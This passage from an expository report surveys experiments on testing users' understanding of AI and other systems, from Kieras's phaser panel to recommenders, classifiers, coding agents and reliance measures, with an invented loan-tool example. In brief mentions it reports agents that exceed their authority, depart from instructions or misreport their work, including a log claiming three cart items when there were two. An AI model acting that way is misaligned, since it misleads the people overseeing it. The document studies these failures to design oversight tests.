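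The *Star Trek* lesson contained a story, some invented physics and a description of how the parts connect. Kieras (1984) separated these in a third experiment with 30 people, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Each person tried each of the ten situations once, without having learned any procedures.

Some participants learned the connections without the story. In their text, the phaser bank was a "pulser" and the accumulators were "activators", with no explanation of what any component did or why it was there. Others learned the story and the physics by reading about matter, antimatter and dilithium crystals and studying a diagram of an idealised phaser system. They passed a quiz on it but learned nothing about the panel's own controls or how they were connected.

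| Average actions per situation | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Connections not taught | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Connections taught | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Teaching the connections cut the average from 21.0 actions to 6.3. Once people knew the connections, the story added nothing. The story and physics on their own may have helped a little, but the difference between 24.3 actions without them and 17.7 with them was not statistically significant. With only five people in each of those two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

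Kieras also wrote a program to show that knowing how the parts connect is enough to work out how to operate the device. The program stores the diagram as statements about which part feeds which, and applies about 50 general rules to them. It looks for a path that would carry power from the source to the phaser bank, lists the control settings that open the path, and makes those settings. If the phasers do not fire, it uses the lights to identify the failed part and looks for another path. Kieras compared the points where the program makes inferences with the pauses in people's actions, and found that the program explained a reasonable share of the variation in people's timing.

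Kieras's final report turns these results into two criteria for deciding what to teach:

- The knowledge has to be specific enough for the user to infer the exact operating steps.
- The user has to gain something from inferring the steps instead of memorising them.

The telephone fails the second criterion because dialling is easy to learn by rote. Much of a word processor fails one or the other. Nobody needs an explanation of why the up-arrow key moves the cursor up. And a user can't work out from knowing how computers work that typing "EUN" closes the program, because the designer chose those letters arbitrarily. Kieras thinks the same reasoning explains a common complaint about electronics training, that theory is little use for repairing equipment. Technicians often repair a complex system by tracing power or signals from module to module and replacing the faulty one. To do this, they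 need to know how the modules connect, but not the physics of a transistor.

By these criteria, it is worth teaching clerks a small part of the loan tool's rule. Suppose an applicant disputes a missed payment and the lender needs a week to check the record. If the applicant has a modest income, the score will be 50 or 30 depending on the result, which is too low for approval either way. A clerk who knows that approval takes both a clean record and a high income can tell the applicant this at once, although the record may still need correcting. If the applicant has a high income, the score will be 75 or 40, so the decision depends on the check. The clerk doesn't need to know the weights to work out either case. A lecture on how lenders build statistical models from past loans would not help clerks use the tool, just as the dilithium crystals did not help people operate the device. Clerks would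 still have to learn the lender's policy on overtime separately, like the letters "EUN".

### Calculators, databases and text editors

Other studies of the period gave mixed results, and later accounts of them sometimes conflict. Kieras writes that almost all attempts to show a benefit with systems like text editors had failed, citing a 1982 experiment by Foss, Smith and Rosson as an example. Carroll and Olson's review, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, describes the same experiment as a success, in which students who learned to think of the editor's files as file folders learned more in less time. The review also says that Kieras and Bovair's device models brought no benefit over rote learning, which contradicts Kieras and Bovair's own report. Given these conflicts, it is safer to check the original experiments where possible.

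Halasz and Moran's calculator study fits the inference hypothesis well. As Carroll and Olson describe it, one group of students learned step-by-step sequences for standard calculations. A second group's instructions also explained the calculator's internal registers and stack, where it stores numbers while it works. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, so a test with only those problems would have shown no effect, but the second group did better on new problems.

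However, learning a model does not always help people solve new problems. In another experiment from the review, Schlager and Ogden taught students to write database queries. Some of the training materials included a model of the system, and some included a method for forming queries. Both helped students learn the types of query they covered faster, but students had trouble with queries that differed from what they had learned. This suggests that a model helps with a new task only if it covers the part of the system that the task depends on. It also shows that a good method can sometimes help as much as an explanation of how the system works.

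The choice of tasks can therefore decide a test's result, because any benefit of knowing how the system works is more likely to show when people face faults or new goals than when they do routine tasks. If clerks will mostly handle routine cases, a test full of rare faults will exaggerate how much the extra lesson is worth to the lender.

### Showing a model without teaching it

Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, tested a version of the phaser panel on a computer screen. The result seems to contradict Kieras and Bovair's. Fifty people each used one of five displays. Some saw only the panel, and others saw the panel with the diagram of its inside. The remaining displays added arrows showing the next step or let people operate the diagram instead of the panel.

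On each trial, participants chose from seven procedures until they found the one that worked. Those who saw only the panel made an average of 2.55 wrong choices and took 25.6 seconds, compared with 3.28 wrong choices and 34.2 seconds for those who also saw the diagram. None of the other displays did better than the panel alone on either measure.

This is weak evidence against teaching people how a device works, because Staderman did not teach it. Kieras and Bovair's participants had to pass a quiz on the device model, while Staderman's only had the diagram on the screen. Several of them said that they had not connected it with the panel, and some found the display cluttered. The parts of the diagram were also arranged differently from the controls. The experiment does suggest that adding a diagram to a screen can distract people who have not learned to use it.

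The task was also a poor test of understanding. The first procedure on the list was correct in about 30 percent of trials, the second in 20 percent, and each of the other five in 10 percent. Someone who knew nothing about the device could try them in order, and would on average make

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.2

wrong choices per trial. That is better than the average of any of the five groups. Staderman acknowledges that the task may have been too easy and that many people used this strategy.

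The statistical tests also overstate how certain the differences are. Each display had 250 trials, but these came from only ten people, and the analysis treats every trial as independent. A few slow or confused people could therefore account for much of the difference between two displays. Analyzing one average per person would have avoided this.

### A music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues studied a system closer to present-day AI, because it learned from its users and nobody could write down the correct way to operate it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. A user started a station by naming an artist and could then adjust it by rating songs, telling it to prefer or avoid certain words, or ruling out songs by criteria such as decade.

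Almost none of the 62 participants had a background in computer science. About half had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. The others had the same tutorial plus another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. Everyone then used AuPair on their own for five days. They were asked to spend at least two hours on it and create at least three stations.

The extra lesson explained where AuPair got its descriptions of artists, what it measured in the audio files, and how it decided that two artists were similar. AuPair judged similarity using tf-idf, a common measure of how important a word is to a text. It usually multiplies the number of times a word appears in a text by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* the number that contain the word. If 53 of 5,300 artists' descriptions contain "Merseybeat" and 530 contain "oldies", the factor is log 100 for "Merseybeat" and log 10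 for "oldies", so each mention of "Merseybeat" counts twice as much. A user who knows this can infer that rare, specific words will steer a station better than common ones, which is the kind of inference from mechanism to action that Kieras and Bovair had in mind.

### The comprehension score

Kulesza and colleagues tested everyone's understanding after the tutorial and again on the fifth day. Each of six multiple-choice questions described a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the options they could eliminate, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The score is

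score = Σ (correctness × confidence), summed over the six questions

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Scores can therefore range from −24 to 24. An invented user might answer like this:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Right | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | Right | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Wrong | 4 | −4 |
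| Total | 4 right | | 4 |

The weighting separates people who know an answer from people who guess it, and it penalises confident mistakes. The total therefore depends heavily on confidence. Another user with the same four right answers would score 14 with full confidence in those and the lowest confidence in the two mistakes, but −4 with the lowest confidence in the right answers and full confidence in the mistakes. Someone who picks at random and always reports a confidence of 1 will average −3, not 0, because three of the four options are wrong.

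An examiner who reuses the score should also be careful about explaining it to the people taking the test, because anyone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong can expect to gain by claiming full confidence. Someone who is 60 percent sure, for example, gains an average of 0.8 points by reporting 4 and only 0.2 by reporting 1. Reporting the number of right answers as well is sensible. Kulesza and colleagues repeated their comparison without the confidence weights and got nearly the same result.

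### What the longer tutorial changed

People who had the longer tutorial, which took an extra 15 minutes, scored significantly higher on both the first day and the fifth. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so five days of use did not make up for the shorter tutorial. But people who had the short tutorial did become more confident with practice. They rated the accuracy of their own understanding at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the fifth, when their ratings were about level with the other group's.

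It is less clear whether the extra lesson helped people get better music. No playlist is objectively correct, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, and final comprehension scores did not predict it. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of skill, because a user can steer a station well and still dislike the results if the library lacks the right music. One participant, for example, said the system was excellent but the music selection was poor.

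Improvement in the score between the two tests was more closely related to what people thought of the system. Those who improved more were more likely to say that their effort had been worthwhile, but the relationship was weak and explained about 7 percent of the variation in their answers. Improvement explained 6 percent of the variation in satisfaction, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that those who improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

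Some of the individual gains and losses were probably due to chance, which is another reason to be cautious about improvement. Neither group improved on average, and with only six questions, changing one answer from wrong to right at full confidence raises the score by eight points. Kulesza and colleagues interpret the gains as real learning, and point out that among people who had the longer tutorial, those who improved more had also adjusted their stations more often. The others showed no such relationship. This could mean that people learn more from using a system if they start with a sound idea of how it works, but the study cannot establish this because it did not vary how much people used AuPair.

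The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Scores on a standard questionnaire rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the longer tutorial and 16 of the 32 who had the shorter one. Kulesza and colleagues report a significant result, but they compared the 22 out of 30 with an even split, not with the other group. Comparing the two proportions directly gives a *p* value of about 0.06. The two groups reported similar mental effort, so the extra information did not seem to overwhelm anyone.

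### A test of action used to measure structure

Kulesza and colleagues' comprehension questions test operational understanding, because they are about which action will achieve a goal. The researchers treat the score as a measure of how sound a person's mental model is, and their longer tutorial was meant to give people a structural model. But a user could learn that "Merseybeat" works better than "oldies" by trying both, and answer correctly without knowing why. Someone else could explain tf-idf perfectly and still pick the wrong control because they had forgotten what the controls did.

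The higher scores therefore show that people who had a lesson on how AuPair works were better at choosing what to do with it, but they do not show directly that people learned how it works. The improvement in choices is arguably the more useful finding for deciding whether such lessons help people operate a system. It agrees with Kieras and Bovair's results, although AuPair is much more complicated than the system they studied.

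The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning how the recommender works. Kulesza and colleagues chose the content of the extra lesson by going through every action a user could take and describing how the recommender would respond. This tied the lesson closely to operation, as Kieras's criteria recommend, but it may also have taught people some of the answers directly. The extra lesson also doubled the length of the tutorial, although both groups had the same amount of hands-on time. A fairer comparison would give the other group 15 more minutes on choosing actions for different goals, without explaining why the actions work.

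## Testing whether people can operate the system

A test of operational understanding gives people a goal and checks whether they can reach it with the system. The designer lists users' goals, picks normal and failure cases, defines success, and then chooses what to record. The order matters because a designer who defines success after seeing the results can easily count whatever people did as a pass.

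### Goals and cases

The goals should come from the users' work. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) provide a useful catalogue in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI system for their profession, and sorted what the participants wanted to do with its information into 60 actions. Thirteen happen inside the system, such as correcting data, editing a response or asking for support. Seventeen happen outside it, such as consulting a colleague or giving up on the system. The other 30 are mental, such as recognising the available options or judging how well the model performs.

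A designer can pick the actions in the catalogue that belong to the job. For loan clerks, these might be correcting data, consulting someone about a decision, explaining a decision to someone else, and stopping use of the tool. The definitions also separate tasks that look alike, such as correcting an error in the data and editing the system's response. If a colleague has entered a missed payment by mistake, the clerk should correct the entry and let the tool score the application again, because overwriting the refusal would leave the false record in place.

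Mansi and colleagues recorded 2,190 instances of mental actions and 470 of the other two kinds combined. An examiner can't observe mental actions, so a test has to turn each into a visible choice, such as whether to process a case or refer it. The catalogue is best used as a source of ideas for test questions. It records what 14 people said they would do with a screen that did not respond to clicks, so it is weak evidence of how often each action matters at work.

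*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is a useful source of failure cases because it classifies the failures people report after delegating work to AI agents. Agents may depart from their instructions, waste resources, exceed their authority, misreport what they did or behave rudely. A test should include both obvious failures and ones that are hard to notice, since users don't have to detect a failure themselves when they get an error message.

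### Success and what to record

Success can be hard to define. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, a participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was enough. Several people changed their goal after seeing the results.

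An examiner can write the assumptions into the task, for instance by specifying Saturday visits, or accept any answer that fits the assumptions the person states. The second option is closer to real use but harder to mark consistently.

Accuracy, time, steps and recovery are enough to measure for most purposes. The examiner should check accuracy in the system itself, because participants can be wrong about the result. One participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. Time and steps are mainly useful for comparing people who reached the right result, because someone who misses a problem often finishes early. Recovery covers whether the person noticed a failure, found its cause, fixed it and confirmed the fix.

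For the loan tool, part of the score sheet might look like this:

| Case | Success | Recovery to record |
|---|---|---|
| Routine application | Correct entries and a correct reading of the score | None needed |
| Payment two days late | Entry follows the manual | Whether the clerk looks up the rule |
| Wrong entry has cut the score from 75 to 40 | Corrected entry and a new score of 75 | Whether the clerk notices, finds the entry and rescores |
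| Tool shows no score | Clerk refers the file | Time before the clerk stops retrying |

### Completing a task or choosing an action

The most direct test is to have people complete a task with the working system. This shows whether they can find the controls, enter the right information and recognise a usable result. It misses failures that do not occur during the test, and it does not show why someone succeeded. With a capable agent, a person may pass by pasting in the examiner's instructions and accepting the output without checking it.

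Testers can also describe a situation and ask what the person would do. The questions in the music-recommender study were of this kind. Such questions require few resources and can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to stage. However, the description usually reveals that something is wrong, so the person doesn't have to notice it. A clerk who reads about an error may correctly choose "check the payment record" from four options but overlook the same error in a real file. These questions also don't test whether the clerk can carry out the chosen action.

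### Correcting a classifier

Some systems learn from their users, so operating them includes correcting them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It had learned from only five messages in each folder, and another 1,185 were unsorted. The 77 participants, none of whom had programming experience beyond an introductory course, had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

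The 37 people in the control group could only label messages as hockey or baseball. The other 40 could also see the reasons for each prediction, and could add words to the program's list, remove them or change their importance.

The program is a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the size of each folder with how common each word is in it. Suppose the hockey folder has twice as many messages as the baseball folder, "Stanley" is four times as common in hockey messages, and "player" is equally common in both. If a message contains each word once and no other word on the list, the odds that it is about hockey are

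2 × 4 × 1 = 8 to 1

or about 89 percent. A user who makes "Stanley" more important for hockey raises the 4.

Kulesza and colleagues scored the finished classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there, with recall, the share of messages belonging there that the program finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

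| Average | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 recalculated with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The two F1 rows give opposite rankings. During the experiment, the program used a short list of words, and the group that could edit the list did better. When the researchers later recalculated the results with every word, the control group did better because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. With equal numbers of corrections, the control group never did better. Which group did better could therefore depend on whether the goal is the best classifier after half an hour or the most improvement per correction.

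The understanding score came from a written test. Participants saw three messages about swimming and tennis and explained how the program would classify 12 new ones if it had learned only from those three. A researcher marked only the reasons, since people could guess the topics. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the explanation group averaged 6.8 points out of 8 and the control group 2.8. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, where they averaged 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, respectively. People could evidently correct the program well without understanding folder size, one of the two things that determine its predictions.

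The explanation group also got the word controls, which alone might have produced the better classifiers, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped people correct the program. This group could also see a list of important words during the written test, while the control group could not. Understanding and F1 were weakly correlated across all participants (ρ = 0.28), but this could be only because one group scored higher on both. Two more groups, one with only the explanations and one with only the word controls, would have helped separate these effects.

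### Correcting an agent's work

Agents are harder to correct because they return finished work that may look right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

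Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. The researchers also recorded how far each person got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the two remaining defects without going through these stages.

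In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five, they produced it but did not see what it meant, and in four, they recognised the defect but could not fix it. Most of these people needed help deciding what to test, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. Nearly everyone checked the code, so counting how many people did would have been even less informative.

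Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. They spent 62 percent of that time without typing when they succeeded and 43 percent when they failed, possibly because they were reading or thinking. An examiner who treats speed or activity as a sign of skill could therefore rank people in the wrong order.

The choice and order of cases also affect the result. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another, so a test with a single defect is a poor measure of a person's general ability. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it is still sensible not to put every silent defect right after a visible failure, because people may be more alert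 then than they usually are at work.

### Deciding when to accept advice

Many systems only give advice, and operating them well requires appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this takes two figures. Suppose a user decides 40 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 30 and wrong in 10. The user follows 27 of the 30 correct recommendations and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones:

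correct advice followed = 27 / 30 = 90%

wrong advice rejected = 4 / 10 = 40%

If each case has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. The user then gets 27 + 4 = 31 of the 40 cases right, or 77.5 percent, only slightly more than the 75 percent that someone would get by accepting all the advice without reading it. A sceptic who followed only 21 of the 30 correct recommendations but rejected all 10 wrong ones would also get 31 right.

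Overall accuracy hides these differences because it depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, *F* the share of correct advice the user follows and *R* the share of wrong advice the user rejects, then

accuracy = *aF* + (1 − *a*)*R*

The table shows what would happen to each person's accuracy if the AI got better or worse while *F* and *R* stayed the same.

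| User | *F* | *R* | AI right in 50% | AI right in 75% | AI right in 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 90% | 40% | 65% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Sceptic | 70% | 100% | 85% | 77.5% | 71.5% |

The 40 percent is also much less certain than the 90 percent because it comes from only ten cases. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent. Adding more cases with wrong advice would narrow the interval, but it would make the AI seem less reliable than it is, which could change how people treat its advice.

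The final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows how overall accuracy can obscure the share of wrong answers people catch. Twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using either a standard display of its actions or a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the standard display and 77 percent with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

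### What people thought before the advice

These percentages have another weakness, which *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, points out. A person who agrees with correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may have had the same answer in mind anyway. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice and another afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the first answer differs from the advice. If the user in the example had answered first, the 40 cases might look like this:

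| Advice | First answer agreed | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, then kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (30 cases) | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong (10 cases) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The user switched to correct advice in 5 of 8 disagreements, or 63 percent, which is called relative AI reliance. They kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 4 of 6 cases, or 67 percent, which is called relative self-reliance. These rates make the user look worse at accepting good advice and better at resisting bad advice than the original 90 and 40 percent did. In four cases the user made the same mistake as the AI, which is more a problem with their knowledge of the task than with their reliance.

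Asking for a first answer makes people think about each case before they see the advice, which they may not do at work. To learn how people behave when the advice is on the screen from the start, a designer should use the simpler percentages, at least for some participants. Researchers also disagree about terms, and reporting the counts avoids the confusion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice can count as "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

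### Learning where a system errs

To know which recommendations to reject, a user needs some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their participants, recruited online, played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that always gave the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off on average when

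4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above 80 percent. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so players could not succeed by being good at spotting defects. They had to learn where Marvin went wrong.

On average, players improved with practice. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour did not matter. Players earned more when a simple pattern described the errors, and generally less when the objects had more features.

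Random errors made learning harder. Players still improved when Marvin was wrong about only some of the objects that fitted a pattern and right about all the others. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 percent of the rest. The best strategy was still to accept Marvin's judgement on objects outside the pattern, which earned an average of 1 cent each, and to press the button for objects that fitted it. But the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50 percent.

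Players could do well without knowing anything about how Marvin worked, so the game tests operational understanding on its own. But a low score may mean that the system's errors are hard to learn, so examiners should not treat differences in scores between systems as differences between users alone. The game was also easier than most jobs. Players found out immediately whether each choice was right, whereas a loan clerk may wait years to learn that an approval was a mistake, and the button was free and never wrong. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who were not trying, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn.

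### Passing without understanding

A person can pass any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with understanding the system, such as luck. In a test with ten accept-or-reject decisions and a pass mark of seven, someone tossing a coin passes 17 percent of the time. With 40 decisions and a pass mark of 28, the chance falls below 1 percent. If the system is right most of the time, always accepting its output usually scores better than tossing a coin, so the designer should calculate both expected scores before setting the pass mark.

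People may also pass the test because the interface guides them. If the loan tool flags every late payment and displays the relevant rule, a new clerk may handle those cases correctly by following the screen. That may be all the lender needs, but the clerk could fail if the flag disappears. Testing an untrained group on the same interface shows how much the screen contributes. If they pass as often as trained clerks, the test does not show that the training taught anything. A bad interface can make people miss errors even when they know what to look for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people overseeing web agents, a split screen forced participants to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

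Skill in the domain is harder to separate from skill with the system. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests the test measured programming ability at least as much as skill with agents. Similarly, many participants in the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves in a browser.

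The usual remedy is to test people on comparable cases without the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. On average, people got 55.5 percent right alone. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71 percent by itself, and by 16 points with a weaker model, which scored 39 percent.

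People who did best alone did not always do best with AI. The highest correlation that Riedl and Weidmann estimated between the two abilities was 0.64, so a test without the AI would partly miss the ability to work with it. They also tested the models alone, which is a useful comparison for any task an agent could complete by itself. If the agent scores 90 percent when the examiner pastes in the instructions, a user who also scores 90 percent has not shown any skill. These comparisons work better for groups than for individuals, because each person in the study answered only about 16 questions. An examiner would need many more cases to certify one clerk.

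## Testing whether people know how the system works

To test structural understanding, an examiner asks people to describe the system and marks their descriptions against an answer key. The key is easy to write for the loan tool, which follows a one-line rule. For most AI systems, someone first has to decide what counts as a correct description.

### What counts as the right answer

The answer key for a test about a neural network could describe the network's architecture, its training process, or its computation. The architecture is how the network's parts are arranged. The training process is the data and procedure that set its internal numbers. The computation is what the trained network does to turn an input into an output. Developers know the architecture and training process because they chose them, but they only partly know the computation because nobody wrote the numbers by hand.

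These keys can differ a lot, even for a small system. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that plays a simple war game, controlling a tank and earning points by attacking enemy forts. Its architecture has a separate small network for each of six kinds of reward. Each network predicts how many points of its kind an attack will bring, and the agent picks the attack with the highest predicted total. The agent learned by playing 30,000 games, sometimes moving at random to try things out.

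The trained agent had an unplanned quirk. It often predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly objects while it was aiming at an enemy, even though it seemed never to attack a friendly object if it had another option. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to the random moves in training, some of which had hit friendly objects. A person could know the whole architecture and still not know about this quirk.

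Anderson and colleagues marked people's descriptions of the agent mainly against four concepts that its designers wanted it to follow: act consistently, maximise its score, attack enemies and not friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. The agent did not always follow the last one. One participant correctly predicted a move by reasoning that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone who generalised from that move would have contradicted the fourth concept, and so the marking standard.

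The system can also change after the examiner has written the answer key. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) studied software that estimated whether office managers were free to be interrupted. The researchers stopped the software from learning once people began using it, so that they could compare everyone's beliefs with the same system. An examiner who tests people on a commercial chatbot can't stop it from changing, but can at least record the version and the date.

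### When the key is itself an explanation

If nobody can read the computation directly, an examiner may be tempted to use a simplified account from an explanation method as the key. The loan tool shows what can go wrong. Suppose the examiner doesn't know the rule and builds a key from the strongest applicant's feature attributions, 27.5 points for the payment record and 17.5 for income:

score = 30 + 27.5*P* + 17.5*H*

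| No missed payments | High income | Tool's score | Score under the key | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | 30 | Not approved |
| Yes | No | 50 | 57.5 | Not approved |
| No | Yes | 40 | 47.5 | Not approved |
| Yes | Yes | 75 | 75 | Approved |

The answer key gives the same decision as the tool every time, so checking how often they agree would not reveal the key's error. In the tool, high income is worth more to an applicant with a clean record, but the key treats the two advantages as simply adding up. A clerk who describes the tool correctly is therefore marked wrong, while one who says that the advantages add up gets credit for a false belief. A test marked this way measures how well people have learned the explanation.

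Something similar could have happened in the office study. Tullio and colleagues gave half the participants a display of the features behind each estimate, but included only features that were important and easy to interpret. For one manager, the selected features predicted interruptibility with 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 98.2 percent for the full model. A person who memorised everything this manager's display could show would still not have known everything the software used. For two of the other three managers, the selected features were as accurate as the full model.

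An examiner who has to use an approximate key can test its claims one at a time. For example, raising the income of two applicants, one with a missed payment and one without, exposes the interaction and shows that a fixed 17.5 is wrong. The examiner should remove any claims that fail. The remaining claims can still make a good enough key, like Páez's subway map.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, suggest testing people on a mock AI with known rules, so that researchers have an answer key. In their example, the AI diagnoses diabetes from patient profiles. Researchers can build in the kinds of faults that poor training data causes and see whether people discover them. This works for comparing types of explanation, but it doesn't help a lender find out whether its clerks understand the tool they use. Schrills and Franke also point out that, without a key, researchers can still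 study which beliefs an explanation changes, although they can't say whether the new beliefs are better.

### Ways to draw out an account

According to the 2019 literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, researchers usually study people's mental models through structured interviews or by asking people questions while they do another task. *Metrics for Explainable AI* lists the strengths and weaknesses of about a dozen methods, five of which cover most needs.

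| Method | Task for the loan tool | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free explanation | Explain how the tool reaches a decision | Transcribing and coding long answers | Favours fluent speakers, and people leave out what seems obvious |
| Diagram | Draw what happens between the two answers and the decision | Drawing time and follow-up questions | Favours people who are used to diagrams |
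| Cued retrospection | Describe the tool's steps just after scoring a file | An interview with each person | People may invent an account on the spot |
| Comparison with an expert's account | Say what is right and wrong in a written explanation | An expert's time | The text supplies ideas the person did not have |
| Questions about components | Say whether the tool considers age | Careful question writing | The question can suggest the answer |

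Asking people to explain the system in their own words gives the richest information, but it can also teach them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites research showing that people learn by explaining things to themselves. If the same people explain the system before and after a lesson, some of their improvement may come from the first test. Comparing them with a group that takes only the second test would show how much.

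Asking people to draw a diagram works well for systems with many parts. Each arrow is a claim about how two parts are related, but it can mean that one causes the other, comes before it or sends data to it. People therefore need to explain their arrows, either by talking while they draw or by answering questions afterwards.

In cued retrospection, the interviewer asks about the system right after the person has used it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests asking for the system's major components or steps, and for situations in which it might give wrong answers. A recording can help people remember. In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024), Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues used video in interviews with nine people who had just explained a board game to someone. The researchers sorted statements into "architecture", such as the pieces and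 rules, and "relevance", such as strategy and what the rules are for. Sorting answers about the loan tool in the same way would help, because people asked how it works often talk about what it is for.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* describes an exercise called ShadowBox Lite that compares people's understanding with an expert's. Participants read an explanation of, for example, a car's cruise control, list what is good and bad about the explanation, and then compare their list with an expert's. The exercise is quick but may not bring out everything a person believes. An examiner who uses it as a test should mark only the list that the person wrote before seeing the expert's. In a related method, the examiner plants errors in the explanation for people to find. If the explanation gives a false pass mark of 50, a clerk who spots the error evidently knows the real one, but missing it may only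 mean that the clerk read carelessly.

Tullio and colleagues' interviews are a good model for questions about components. The researchers asked which information the software used, how important each piece was and how the software combined them, then asked participants to check the answers against their own experience. Open questions should come before narrow ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, the interviewer asked "How do you think ChatGPT generates responses?" and then asked whether its responses describe how it arrived at the answer. The second question introduced an idea that some people may never have considered.

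Multiple-choice versions take less work to mark. Schrills and Franke propose, but did not test, a method in which people build rules from lists of conditions. For the loan tool, a person might choose "if income is high" and "no missed payments", and then say whether the combination makes approval more or less likely. However, the lists show people which information could matter.

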